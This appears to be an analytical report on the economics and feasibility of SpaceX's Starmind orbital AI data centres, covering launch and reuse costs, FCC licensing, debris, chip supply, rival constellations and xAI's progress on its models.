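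Making the computer smaller doesn't shrink the radiator it needs, because the same chips at the same power give off the same heat. Nvidia's announcement mentions liquid loops and radiators that unfold in orbit, but according to its product page, its partners are responsible for the cooling, solar panels, communications and spacecraft. SpaceX therefore has to make most of Starmind's unproven parts work. *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the first launch is due in 2027.

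## What computing in orbit would cost

Musk forecasts that space will be the "lowest-cost way to generate AI compute" within two to three years. If computing in orbit cost more than computing on the ground, SpaceX could still build Starmind, but it would need customers willing to pay the difference.

The deadline depends on when Musk made the forecast. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, by the engineer Kees van Berkel (2026), dates it to October 2025, which would make it due between October 2027 and October 2028. But the paper cites SpaceX's February 2026 announcement of the xAI merger, so February 2028 to February 2029 is more likely. Forethought quotes a similar remark from no later than May 2026, "within two years, maybe three", which gives much the same dates.

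SpaceX was more careful when writing to investors. In a May 2026 filing with the American securities regulator, which van Berkel quotes, the company wrote that the timeline for launching 100 gigawatts a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

### What orbit has to beat

Turyshev reduces the cost question to one condition. For each kilowatt delivered to the chips, an orbital data centre breaks even if:

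(L + B) × m + link + operations ≤ ground

L is the launch cost per kilogram, B is the cost per kilogram of building and testing the satellite, and m is the mass per kilowatt. The link is the connection to Earth, and operations include insurance and disposal. The right-hand side is the cost per kilowatt of a ground data centre's building, electrical equipment and cooling. Neither side includes the cost of chips, because both kinds of data centre need them.

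Turyshev puts the ground cost at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, depending on the region, the type of cooling and how much backup the site has. The paper's worked example uses 40 kilograms per kilowatt, towards the lower end of its range for a complete satellite. At that mass, launch alone costs:

$1,500 per kilogram × 40 = $60,000 per kilowatt

$100 per kilogram × 40 = $4,000 per kilowatt

Forethought and the consulting firm BCG both put today's launch cost at about $1,500 per kilogram. At that price, launch costs more than the most expensive ground site, not counting the cost of the satellites.

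At $100, $6,000 to $36,000 per kilowatt is left for everything else. SpaceX could spend $150 to $900 per kilogram on the satellite itself if the link and operations were free, but they won't be, and every $1,000 per kilowatt they cost reduces that budget by $25 per kilogram. Solar panels should fit within the satellite budget, since Forethought's figures for panels like Starlink's work out at about $68 per kilogram. Lasers, pumps and control electronics presumably cost much more by weight.

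Reducing a satellite's mass per kilowatt lowers launch costs as much as an equal percentage cut in the launch price per kilogram. At SpaceX's claimed 14 kilograms per kilowatt and today's launch price of $1,500 per kilogram, launch would cost about $21,000 per kilowatt, which is already within the range of ground costs.

The condition compares purchase prices, but a satellite lasts about five years while a building can last 20. A fairer comparison would count a quarter of the ground site's construction cost plus five years of its running costs. Van Berkel puts those running costs at about $0.9 billion a year for a gigawatt, or $4,500 per kilowatt over five years. Ignoring interest, the ground total is then $7,000 to $14,500 per kilowatt. To match that at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, SpaceX would have to build and launch satellites for $175 to $360 per kilogram, compared with $250 to $1,000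 under Turyshev's benchmark. The simple condition therefore makes orbit look more competitive than the fairer comparison does, especially where ground sites are expensive to build.

### Forethought's estimate for one gigawatt

Forethought's May 2026 model spreads the cost of ground buildings over 20 years and writes off satellites after five. It also includes $25.6 billion for chips and other computing hardware in every case.

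| One gigawatt for five years | Launch price per kg | Total | Total without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | – | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, off-grid with full battery backup | – | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Ground, solar with gas backup | – | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Orbit, conservative | $250 | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
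| Orbit, median | $100 | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, optimistic | $50 | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, computing in orbit would cost only 7% less than computing on the ground with grid power. In the optimistic case, it would cost 19% less. Computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of the ground total, so orbit would save only 32% even if rockets and satellites were free.

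The 7% margin comes to $2.6 billion. A six-month wait for launch would erase it, because the chips would lose a tenth of their five-year life, which is worth the same amount. Musk could reply that chips on the ground can also sit idle while they wait for power, and that the delay there is worse. If he is right, the delay matters more than anything in the table.

On a straight line between the conservative and median cases, computing in orbit breaks even with the grid at a launch price of about $130 per kilogram, and with the battery-powered site at about $185. But Forethought also varies the hardware between its cases. Servers are 17% lighter than on the ground in the median case and 54% lighter in the optimistic one, and the cooling differs too. If SpaceX gets its cheap rocket but not the lighter hardware, it will need a launch price below these figures to break even.

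Orbit could win on electricity much sooner than it wins on total cost. Forethought estimates that supplying one kilowatt around the clock takes 17.56 kilograms of Starlink-like panels, which cost $1,198. A ground system with solar panels, batteries and a gas turbine costs $5,590. The launch price at which the two are equal is:

($5,590 − $1,198) ÷ 17.56 = $250 per kilogram

Without the turbine, the ground system needs 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries to get through more than three days of bad weather, and its cost rises to $20,307. Orbit then breaks even at a launch price of almost $1,090 per kilogram, not far below today's price. Musk's argument is therefore strongest for a company that can't get a turbine or a grid connection. But the satellite must also carry the computers, a radiator and everything else, so the total cost breaks even at a much lower launch price than the cost of power alone.

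### What failures do to the bill

Forethought's cost totals for orbit include a 38% surcharge to account for losing 9% of the remaining computing capacity each year. The surcharge applies to launch and all hardware except the chips, because a ground operator would also have to replace failed chips.

Using the 25% from Turyshev's formula would cut about $0.9 billion from the median case and $2.1 billion from the conservative one, so orbit would still cost more than the grid at $250 per kilogram and less at $100.

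The 9% annual failure rate comes from Meta's cluster on the ground. Counting all 419 failures there gives a rate of about 17% per chip per year, so the lower figure presumably leaves out faults in cables and other parts. Even at 17%, the median case would cost only about $0.7 billion more.

Failures that disable working chips, such as a broken pump that shuts down a whole rack, would cost much more. Losing an extra tenth of the computing hardware this way would cost almost $2.6 billion, the whole saving in the median case. Forethought includes some mechanical failures in its 9%, but it assumes the same chip bill in orbit as on the ground, and therefore that no more chips would be wasted in orbit.

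### Why other estimates disagree

BCG is much more pessimistic. It estimates that a megawatt in orbit costs $660 million to $750 million over 20 years, 2.5 to 3 times as much as the $230 million to $300 million it costs on the ground. Bain, another consulting firm, estimates that orbit costs about 50% more per kilowatt. Van Berkel considers launch a modest expense and finds the prospects for inference in orbit promising.

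Much of the difference comes from what they assume about launch:

| Source | Launch price per kg | Mass per kW | Launching one gigawatt | Compared with the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Berkel | $200, expected for Starship | 10 kg | $2 billion | Inference could compete |
| Bain | $600, Falcon 9 | 23 kg | $14 billion | About 50% dearer |
| BCG | $1,500 | 20 kg | $30 billion | 2.5 to 3 times as dear |
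| Turyshev | About $3,400, Falcon 9 | 40 kg | $135 billion | Launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times the infrastructure cost |

Bain says a gigawatt would take roughly 1,000 launches of Falcon 9, SpaceX's current main rocket, at about 23 tons each, which implies a total mass of about 23,000 tons. BCG says launching a gigawatt at $1,500 per kilogram would cost about $30 billion, which implies about 20,000 tons.

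Turyshev and Bain give very different figures for the same rocket. Turyshev uses the public price of a dedicated launch, while Bain's $600 is probably closer to what a launch costs SpaceX. The lower figure is more relevant to Starmind, since SpaceX won't charge itself a profit. A competitor that had to buy its launches would pay more, which could make computing in orbit worthwhile only for SpaceX.

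Van Berkel's $2 billion estimate relies on Musk's own figure of 100 kilowatts per ton. With Turyshev's 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the estimate would be $8 billion. That is still well below van Berkel's $35–60 billion for building a gigawatt data centre on the ground, but it excludes the cost of building the satellites.

Launch accounts for only about a fifth of BCG's total for orbit. Even if launch were free, orbit would still cost at least twice as much as the ground. Chips make up roughly half of the orbital total, at $330 million to $375 million per megawatt, which is more than BCG's figure for an entire ground data centre, chips included. BCG must therefore assume that an orbital operator buys far more chips than a ground operator, or pays far more for them.

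BCG likewise warns that a fault may force the operator to retire a whole satellite, and that unprotected electronics in low orbit can fail within 30 to 50 days. The radiation warning looks too pessimistic for shielded AI chips, given how well Google's TPU did in its test, but the warning about retiring whole satellites is harder to dismiss.

Over the next five to ten years, BCG expects launch costs to fall by 67% and satellites to weigh half as much. Computing in orbit would then cost 1.8 times as much as on the ground if 30% of satellites fail, and 1.5 times as much if 10% do. With larger satellites and full reuse of Starship, it would cost 1.2 times as much at a 10% failure rate and 1.1 times as much at 5%.

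Once Starship launches are cheap, BCG's and Forethought's estimates are much closer than their headline figures suggest. Forethought estimates that computing in orbit would be 7% to 19% cheaper than using the grid, while BCG estimates that it would be 10% to 20% more expensive than computing on the ground. Small changes in chip prices or failure rates could determine which of them is right. Bain expects costs to favour orbit by the mid-2030s if launch costs fall to $50–100 per kilogram.

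All these comparisons apply much better to inference than to training. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites of about the same power, and calculates how much data half the machines can send to the other half each second. The ground network can carry 28,800 terabytes. Satellites with today's laser links can carry about 2 terabytes if they fly in a flat grid, or 10 in a cube. Van Berkel estimates very roughly from this gap that training a frontier model would cost at least 100 times as much in orbit as on the ground.

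Links a hundred times faster would remove much of that penalty, though van Berkel thinks cost-effective training in orbit looks optimistic even ten years from now. Musk's forecast covers all AI compute, including training, so it will almost certainly be wrong in 2029, though a version limited to inference could be right.

### How reuse makes launches cheaper

Starship has two stages. A booster called Super Heavy lifts the rocket through the lower atmosphere, then an upper stage, usually called the ship, carries the satellites to orbit. SpaceX wants to catch both with mechanical arms on the launch tower and fly them again. Forethought assumes that a booster costs $60 million to build and a ship $30 million, so the launch cost per kilogram is:

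(booster cost ÷ its flights + ship cost ÷ its flights + cost of running each flight) ÷ payload

If SpaceX throws both stages away, a flight costs $95 million, including $5 million to run it. With a payload of 200 tons, that is $475 per kilogram. If each stage flies ten times, the calculation becomes:

($6 million + $3 million + $5 million) ÷ 150,000 kilograms = $93 per kilogram

The payload is smaller because the stages have to keep some fuel for landing.

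| Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Cost of each flight | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95 million | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $41 million | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $14 million | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | $51 |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | $19 |

Reusing only the booster would not be enough, because building a new ship for every flight would keep the cost at about $194 per kilogram even if boosters were free. SpaceX also has to recover the ship, which comes back from orbit much faster than the booster and gets far hotter.

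Repairs could also push the cost above $100 per kilogram. To stay below that with ten flights per stage, SpaceX can spend only about $6 million on running each flight, including repairs and fuel. If replacing parts of the heat shield and checking the engines brought that to $20 million, the cost would rise to $193 per kilogram, eliminating most of the benefit of recovering the ship.

Averaging ten flights per stage also requires losing no more than about one stage in every ten flights. SpaceX has done better than that with Falcon boosters, which typically fly around 15 times and have flown as many as 33 times. It has never reused a Falcon upper stage, so the Falcon record is better evidence for how often Starship's booster can be reused than for how often its upper stage can.

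Forethought's assumed payload of 150 tons may also be too high for Starmind. A dawn–dusk orbit passes near the poles, so the rocket gets no help from the Earth's rotation and can carry less. At 100 tons per flight, launch would cost $140 per kilogram in the ten-flight case, slightly above the price at which computing in orbit breaks even with computing on grid power.

### What Starship has done so far

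SpaceX had flown Starship 15 times by mid-November 2026. The first 13 flights were suborbital, and the 14th reached orbit on 28 September. Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth; rocket splashes down north of Hawaii* (2026) reports that one of the ship's six engines shut down early, but the ship reached orbit with a second burn and released 26 Starlink satellites. These were the first working satellites Starship had delivered.

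Flight 15 on 13 November carried another 26. The ship returned to Texas about 22 and a half hours later and the tower caught it, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX had never recovered a ship this way before, and the catch is the most important step so far towards the prices in Forethought's table.

Starship had therefore put 52 satellites into orbit. At van Berkel's figure of two tons each, they weighed about 104 tons, or 52 tons per flight. SpaceX may have chosen light loads for early tests. But if Starship always carried 52 tons, launches would cost about $270 per kilogram even if each stage flew ten times.

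SpaceX caught several older Starship boosters and flew at least one of them again, but it hasn't recovered any from the four flights of Version 3, the larger model it introduced in May. On the first of those flights, several engines malfunctioned as the booster tried to return, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026). In July the landing burn appeared to fail and the booster exploded when it hit the water, according to Cameron and Kovac's *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight* (2026).

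The September booster came down under control in the sea, as SpaceX had planned. In November SpaceX intended to catch both stages but had to abandon the booster catch. Xinhua describes an offshore splashdown, while Inquisitr's *SpaceX catches Starship from space for the first time* (2026) reports that the booster exploded over the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX still loses the more expensive stage on every flight, but it has made boosters reusable before and will probably solve this problem.

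No ship had flown twice by mid-November. Whether one can fly again cheaply depends mainly on the heat shield, which has to withstand more than 1,400°C without needing expensive repairs. Musk has called this the "biggest remaining problem" for Starship. After the July flight, Dan Rasky, who studied heat-shield materials at NASA for almost four decades, called the current design "a dead-end" for full and rapid reuse (Lapointe, 2026, *Starship's Heat Shield Looked Great After Flight 13*). November's catch shows that a ship can survive the return, but SpaceX won't know how much repair a ship needs until it prepares one to fly again.

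### How late Starship is running

In 2017 Musk presented a plan to land cargo on Mars in 2022 with an earlier version of Starship. In September 2019 he said SpaceX would try to get Starship to orbit within six months, but it took seven years. NASA chose Starship in 2021 for a Moon landing then planned for 2024. It now aims for 2028, partly because of delays elsewhere in its programme.

In February 2022, Musk said he was confident that a Starship flight would cost less than $10 million within two or three years. Forethought estimates that reaching that cost would require flying each stage between 10 and 25 times. By February 2025, SpaceX hadn't flown any Starship stage twice.

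SpaceX has come closer to meeting its most recent targets. It aimed to finish developing Starship by late 2026. *Did SpaceX Discover A Starship Problem?* (SunkenCiv, 2026) repeats a YouTube channel's description of a NASA schedule for the last quarter of that year, in which SpaceX was due to catch a ship, catch and refly a Version 3 booster, and launch from Florida by the end of December. By mid-November, it had caught the ship but not a Version 3 booster.

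SpaceX's history with Falcon 9 gives a rough idea of how long the remaining work could take. The company first landed a Falcon booster in December 2015, reflew one 15 months later, and flew a single booster for the tenth time in May 2021, almost five and a half years after the first landing. At the same pace, a Starship upper stage would make its tenth flight in 2032.

SpaceX could well go faster this time. It has much more experience, it designed Starship for reuse from the start, and it has its own satellites to launch, so it doesn't need to persuade customers to fly on a used rocket. But to get a ship to ten flights by February 2029, it would have to move more than twice as fast as it did with Falcon, and with a stage that is harder to reuse.

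Forethought expects orbital data centres to become competitive in three to five years, roughly 2029 to 2031, if Starship stays on track. For Musk's forecast to hold, they would have to be competitive by about 2029, the early end of that range. Even then, the first Starmind satellites would be only about two years old, so SpaceX would not yet know how many will last the five years that its costs depend on.

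## Whether SpaceX could exceed everyone else combined

Even if orbit becomes the cheapest place to run AI, SpaceX may not end up with more compute than everyone else combined. To win "in space", as Musk put it on 19 March, SpaceX only needs more compute in orbit than any rival. For his 16 March post to prove correct, SpaceX would need more than half of the world's compute, counting both ground and orbit. For SpaceX to reach that share through launches, most of the world's new compute would have to go to orbit for years, and SpaceX would have to own most of what was launched.

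The first of these could come true without the others. In Forethought's slow scenario, orbital data centres reach about 4 gigawatts in 2031. If SpaceX owned all of them, it would have won in space with about 3% of the world's data-centre capacity. Even if most new compute went to orbit after that, the data centres already on the ground would keep running, and other companies would own some of the satellites.

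### Musk's 100 gigawatts a year

Musk's case for overtaking everyone rests on one multiplication, which van Berkel quotes:

1,000,000 tons a year × 100 kilowatts per ton = 100 gigawatts a year

The arithmetic is right, but 100 kilowatts per ton means 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which is lighter than the 14 that SpaceX itself now publishes. The satellites also wear out. If they last five years, the compute in orbit comes only from the last five years of launches, and if 9% of the remaining chips fail each year, about 80% of the chips in a fleet of mixed ages would still work. So the compute SpaceX could keep running is:

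yearly launches × 5 × 0.8 = 4 × yearly launches

| Mass per kilowatt | Where the figure comes from | Added by a million tons a year | Kept running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | Musk | 100 GW | 400 GW |
| 14 kg | SpaceX's product page | 70 GW | 280 GW |
| 17–29 kg | 30 to 50 satellites per Starship | 34–59 GW | 140–235 GW |
| 34–59 kg | Turyshev's complete satellite | 17–29 GW | 70–120 GW |

If satellites were as heavy as Turyshev's, launching a million tons a year would at best keep about as much compute in orbit as the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030.

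Launching a million tons a year would take about 6,700 Starship flights at 150 tons each, or 18 a day. In 2025 SpaceX launched 12 to 16 Falcon rockets a month. The number of ships is less of a problem than the number of flights. SpaceX would need fewer than 20 ships if each could fly again the next day, and about 110 with six days between flights.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American rocket launches, currently caps Starship at 145 flights a year across its sites. Forethought estimates that this would put only about half a gigawatt a year into orbit. Using SpaceX's figure for weight, it would be about 1.5 gigawatts. Forethought thinks the government will probably raise the cap, since the current administration wants to help commercial space companies. But Musk's plan needs 46 times as many flights, and the added noise and air traffic disruption could create new opposition.

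Musk has also said there is "a path to launching 1TW/year from Earth", which is ten times as much. With the same rocket and satellites, that would require a launch every eight minutes.

It isn't clear who would buy so much compute, either. Van Berkel points out that forecasts for new data centres worldwide in 2030 are well below 100 gigawatts a year. Musk could answer that cheap compute creates its own demand, as it has before, but the price would have to fall much further than the 7% to 19% that Forethought thinks orbit might save.

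### What the FCC approved

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio use in the United States, gave SpaceX permission for up to one million Starmind satellites. It was the first American licence for a constellation of data centres. *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026) quotes the order's reasoning that SpaceX would "pioneer emergent technology that advances American leadership in space and artificial intelligence".

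For now SpaceX can use only part of this permission. It had asked for orbits up to 2,000 kilometres high, but the FCC allowed only six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometres. *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* (Riley, 2026) reports that SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris met the rules only below 600 kilometres. SpaceX must file a final debris plan before it puts anything in the four bands above that height, where the air is so thin that a dead satellite can take decades to fall.

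SpaceX had also asked to move some of the higher satellites into disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun when they wear out, instead of bringing them down within five years. The FCC put off that decision because it didn't have enough information.

Three of the objections came from Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. In its petition, Amazon Leo (2026), Amazon's satellite internet business and a Starlink competitor, singled out SpaceX's promise of a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the full power of the Sun. According to Gizmodo, Amazon complained that the application lacked basic details, including the satellites' design and how SpaceX would avoid collisions. Amazon also said that launching the constellation could take centuries. It would take 400 years at the 2025 rate of about 2,500 Starlink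 satellites a year, but that doesn't account for Starship, which SpaceX is building to launch far more.

The astronomers called the plan "an unprecedented threat to the visual integrity of the night sky" (Via Satellite, 2026). Infrared astronomy may suffer most, because the radiators of a full constellation would emit at least 175 gigawatts of infrared light. Some of the more alarming descriptions don't apply to Starmind. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) describes objects that would look almost as wide as the Moon from Earth, but these would be single structures four kilometres across.

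The FCC rejected all three petitions. According to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026), it found that its rules set no limit on constellation size and that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. The licence covers only a radio system that backs up the satellites' laser links. So the approval removes a legal obstacle, but it does not establish that the plan will work or that a million satellites would be safe.

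SpaceX has until 25 November 2033 to get its first satellite working. It must have 10% of the constellation in orbit by the same date in 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. That gives it twelve years to launch half and fourteen to launch them all, which is generous compared with the six and nine years the FCC gave Amazon for its 3,232 satellites in a separate order (FCC, 2026).

Riley writes that missing any of the deadlines would void the licence, but Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) says the authorisation doesn't specify whether SpaceX has to launch all one million. SpaceX will at least have to report twice a year how many satellites it has launched and retired, which should make its progress easy to follow.

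### A million satellites compared with the ground

A million satellites at 175 kilowatts each would supply their chips with 175 gigawatts. According to the IEA, the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. The full constellation would use more than three times as much power as all of them combined.

But SpaceX doesn't have to finish the constellation until 2040, and data centres on the ground will keep growing. The IEA's projection of 114 gigawatts for 2030 is roughly double the 2025 figure. If the ground went on doubling every five years, which is an extrapolation and not an IEA forecast, the licence deadlines would look like this:

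| Deadline | Satellites | Starmind | Ground | Starmind's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 17.5 GW | 228 GW | 7% |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 87.5 GW | 346 GW | 20% |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 175 GW | 457 GW | 28% |

On this path, capacity on the ground passes 175 gigawatts in about 2033. SpaceX would need all one million satellites by then to have more capacity than everyone else combined, but the licence requires only one satellite by that year.

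Data centres on the ground could grow more slowly. If they kept adding about 12 gigawatts a year after 2030, the average the IEA projects for 2025 to 2030, they would reach about 230 gigawatts in 2040, and Starmind's share would be 43%. Counting only AI compute also raises SpaceX's share. If Patel's 20 to 25 gigawatts of AI compute grow 25% a year until 2030 and then double every five years, they reach 195 to 245 gigawatts in 2040, and Starmind would have 42% to 47% of the total. SpaceX's own data centres on the ground could then bring its share above half. But these shares assume that every chip in orbit works. If a fifth of them have failed, the constellation has 140 gigawatts instead of 175.

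A licence for a million satellites also doesn't limit each one's power, and SpaceX has already raised the average once. If it eventually flew a million 500-kilowatt satellites, they would have 500 gigawatts, enough to exceed capacity on the ground in 2040 even if that capacity keeps doubling. But they would be much heavier, so SpaceX would need more launches for the same number of satellites.

SpaceX would need larger satellites or another licence to carry out Musk's plan. Adding 100 gigawatts a year takes about 570,000 of today's satellites, so the company would reach its licence's limit of one million in 21 months.

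### Replacing 200,000 satellites a year

Once the constellation is complete, SpaceX would have to replace a fifth of it each year, which is 200,000 satellites, or almost 550 a day. At 30 to 50 satellites per Starship, that would take 4,000 to 6,700 flights a year. Maintaining the constellation would alone require roughly the launch rate that Musk describes for adding 100 gigawatts.

If the satellites weigh three to five tons each, 600,000 to one million tons of old ones would burn up in the atmosphere each year. Van Berkel cites a simulation by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in which 10,000 tons of satellites burn up each year. The aluminium turns into fine particles that spread towards the poles, change temperatures high in the atmosphere by about 1.5°C and weaken the springtime ozone hole. Starmind would burn 60 to 100 times as much. Nobody knows whether the effects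 would grow in proportion, and the FCC has said it isn't the right agency to address the question.

Debris could also disable many satellites a year in a constellation of a million. Starlink has had no confirmed failures from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years, which Forethought finds reassuring, but a million satellites would accumulate that many satellite-years in ten days. By a standard statistical rule, Starlink's record is still consistent with a failure rate of up to one in 9,000 a year, or about 110 failures a year among a million satellites. Debris would also hit Starmind satellites more often than today's Starlinks, because they have roughly ten times the panel area.

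Losing 110 satellites a year would matter little to SpaceX when it is replacing 200,000. The danger is that each destroyed satellite scatters fragments that hit others. Each Starlink satellite already dodges other objects 35 to 40 times a year. At the same rate, Starmind would make about 100,000 manoeuvres a day, and more crowded orbits would probably raise the rate. Forethought doesn't think crowding will stop companies from putting a meaningful share of AI in orbit, but it expects them to need much better traffic control and eventually a way to clean up debris.

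### Where the chips would come from

With 72 chips per satellite, the full constellation needs 72 million chips. Replacements would take another 14.4 million chips a year, and these would draw 35 gigawatts. That is more than Patel thought all AI compute drew in February 2026.

Launching more rockets doesn't increase the supply of chips. The same factories supply chips for orbit and for data centres on Earth, so each chip SpaceX launches is one that nobody can use on the ground. If electricity is the limiting input on the ground, SpaceX has an advantage, because it can use chips that others can't power. Once chips are scarce again, as Musk expects, SpaceX can exceed everyone else combined only by getting more than half of the world's supply. Google will want that supply for its TPUs, and Nvidia has many other customers who can pay.

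Musk plans to make chips at his own factory, Terafab, but neither SpaceX nor Tesla had run an advanced chip factory when the plan became public in March 2026. He estimates that reaching high volume takes five years, so even if construction had started that month, Terafab would not get there until 2031. Until then, SpaceX has to buy chips in the same market as everyone else. Forethought suspects that chips rather than launches may be the limiting input by the time Starship is ready.

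The chips would cost more than the launches. At $100 per kilogram, launching a million tons would cost $100 billion. At Forethought's $25.6 billion per gigawatt, the computing hardware for 100 gigawatts would cost $2.56 trillion, almost four times what the largest American technology companies are spending on compute this year. Keeping the licensed constellation supplied would cost about $900 billion a year. SpaceX's share sale in June raised $75 billion, which would pay for about two gigawatts in orbit at Forethought's median cost.

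These prices will probably fall, and SpaceX could pay for later satellites with what the first ones earn. But its rivals can do the same with their data centres, and several of them start with much larger profits.

### Who else is going to orbit

SpaceX isn't ahead yet, because it hasn't launched any Starmind satellites, while Starcloud and China's Three-Body constellation already have hardware in orbit. Three-Body's 12 satellites are the first of 2,800 that the Chinese company Adaspace plans, according to a report that Marcy cites.

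Smith mentions a list of nine companies planning orbital data centres, five of them American. Starcloud, which raised $250 million in August at a valuation of $2.3 billion, has applied to the FCC for up to 88,000 satellites. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, applied in March for 51,600 under the name Project Sunrise. Broadband Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation* covers a third application, from a company called Orbital. By late November the FCC had approved only SpaceX's application, though it promised to decide on the others quickly.

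Together these three have applied for about 240,000 satellites, less than a quarter of SpaceX's number. But an application costs far less than a satellite, so their rockets are a better guide to what they will build. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tons to low orbit, so it could lift 9 to 15 satellites of Starmind's weight, compared with 30 to 50 on Starship. Blue Origin studied reusing its upper stage from 2021 to 2025 and then shelved the idea. China's Long March 9 should match Starship's 150 tons, but Forethought doesn't expect it to fly until 2030 to 2033. Forethought puts the closest competitors three to five years behind SpaceX.

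During those years, a rival that wants cheap launches will have to buy them from SpaceX. Forethought argues that building orbital data centres at a loss could make sense for SpaceX, because it could secure the best orbits and build up suppliers before anyone else has a comparable rocket. This makes "SpaceX in space" the most believable part of Musk's forecast. The main threat to it in the 2030s is probably China, which would not depend on SpaceX for launches and could make satellites in very large numbers.

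Google both competes with SpaceX and owns part of it. Its Project Suncatcher could launch its first satellites as early as 2027, though Google has no rocket of its own. In January 2015, Google and the investment company Fidelity together paid $1 billion for just under 10% of SpaceX. Later share issues, including those for the xAI merger, have probably reduced that percentage. Google would still make money if SpaceX beat it in space.

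### How soon it could happen

Riley reports that Musk says the first Starmind satellites could reach orbit as early as the third quarter of 2027. Having one satellite in orbit by then would meet the first licence deadline six years early.

Reaching even 1% of the world's compute by the end of 2028 would be hard for SpaceX. The IEA projects that data centres will use about 86 gigawatts by then. One per cent of that is 0.86 gigawatts, which would require 4,900 satellites and 100 to 165 Starship flights. SpaceX would have to make nearly all of those flights within about 15 months of launching its first satellite, and no individual ship had flown twice by mid-November 2026. Counting only AI compute roughly halves the number of flights, but reaching 1% still looks unlikely.

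In Forethought's slow scenario from May 2026, rapid reuse of Starship becomes routine only in mid-2030. By 2031 SpaceX has 18 ships that each need six days between flights. They make 1,095 launches that year, which is the basis for the 4-gigawatt figure.

In its fast scenario, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in 2027, and SpaceX has at least 48 ships by early 2028 and flies them more than 10,000 times that year. By the end of 2030, up to 100 gigawatts of computing is running in orbit. At 100 gigawatts, SpaceX would nearly match the IEA's projection for all data centers on Earth, and Musk would be close to right.

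The first step of the fast scenario has already happened, since Starship began delivering Starlink satellites in September. The rest is hard to believe because of the number of chips it would require. At Starmind's ratio, 100 gigawatts takes about 41 million chips, and SpaceX alone would have to obtain them in about three years, before Terafab could help much. That would be four or five times all the AI compute in the world at the time of Musk's forecast.

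Forethought expects orbital data centres to remain a small share of compute before 2030, but finds it credible that much or even most new compute could go to orbit during the 2030s. On the doubling path, data centres on the ground add about 23 gigawatts a year in the early 2030s. Matching that from orbit would take 2,100 flights a year if satellites are as light as SpaceX claims, or about 6,300 if they weigh what Forethought's scenarios imply. SpaceX could conceivably reach the lower number by the mid-2030s if the ship proves as reusable as Falcon's booster.

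SpaceX would take longer to exceed everyone else combined, because it would still have to outgrow the capacity already on the ground. If it reached Musk's full rate of 100 gigawatts a year in 2035 and sustained it, it would have about 400 gigawatts working in orbit by 2040. Data centres on the ground would have 457 gigawatts by then if their capacity kept doubling. To get ahead, SpaceX would have to take chips and customers that would otherwise have gone to those data centres.

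## SpaceX's own AI models and Musk's record of predicting them

SpaceX can compete in AI without waiting for satellites, because it already owns some very large data centres on the ground. Those data centres help it win only if it trains good models on their chips or rents the chips out at a profit. SpaceX is trying both, and by December 2026 it had done far better at renting.

### Rebuilding xAI

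A week before he forecast that Google would win in the West, Musk admitted that his own AI company, xAI, "was not built right first time around" and said he was rebuilding it from the foundations up. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) dates the statement to 12 March. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, nine of his eleven co-founders and about a dozen senior engineers had left since 2024. Musk played this down, saying that some people suit the early years of a company better than the later ones. But he also apologised to talented people xAI had rejected and began going through their old applications.

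The departures hurt xAI's biggest project, Digital Optimus, also called Macrohard. Tesla and xAI had just announced it as an AI agent meant to do office work by watching a computer screen and using the keyboard and mouse. Teslarati's *Elon Musk teases crazy outlook for xAI against its competitors* (2026) reported that Musk expected people to be able to try it within about six months. Within days of the announcement, the project's leader had left and xAI had reportedly paused the work.

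xAI was also weak at coding, which many businesses pay for. Musk acknowledged that it had failed to build a rival to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to LatestLY (2026). It hired two people from Cursor, a company that makes a popular coding tool, and SpaceX later bought the whole company.

Wildeford's ranking, based on benchmark results and news reporting, came out the same week. It put xAI and Meta about seven months behind the leaders, the Chinese developers nine months behind, and the French company Mistral a year and a half behind. By that estimate, xAI's best model in March was about as good as the leaders' best in August 2025. Such estimates depend a good deal on judgement, so the two months between xAI and the Chinese developers may not mean much. The seven-month gap to the leaders is harder to dismiss, especially since Musk didn't dispute it.

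Musk replied on 14 March that xAI would "catch up this year" and that in three years it would be so far ahead that people would need "the James Webb telescope to see who is in second place".

### How close Grok came in August

xAI very nearly kept the first half of that promise. It released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave it 61 points on the index. That was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one point behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and two behind its Claude Opus 5. Grok 4.3 had scored only 38. Since Anthropic had released Fable 5 in June, xAI had cut its lag from about seven months to a little over two, at least on this index.

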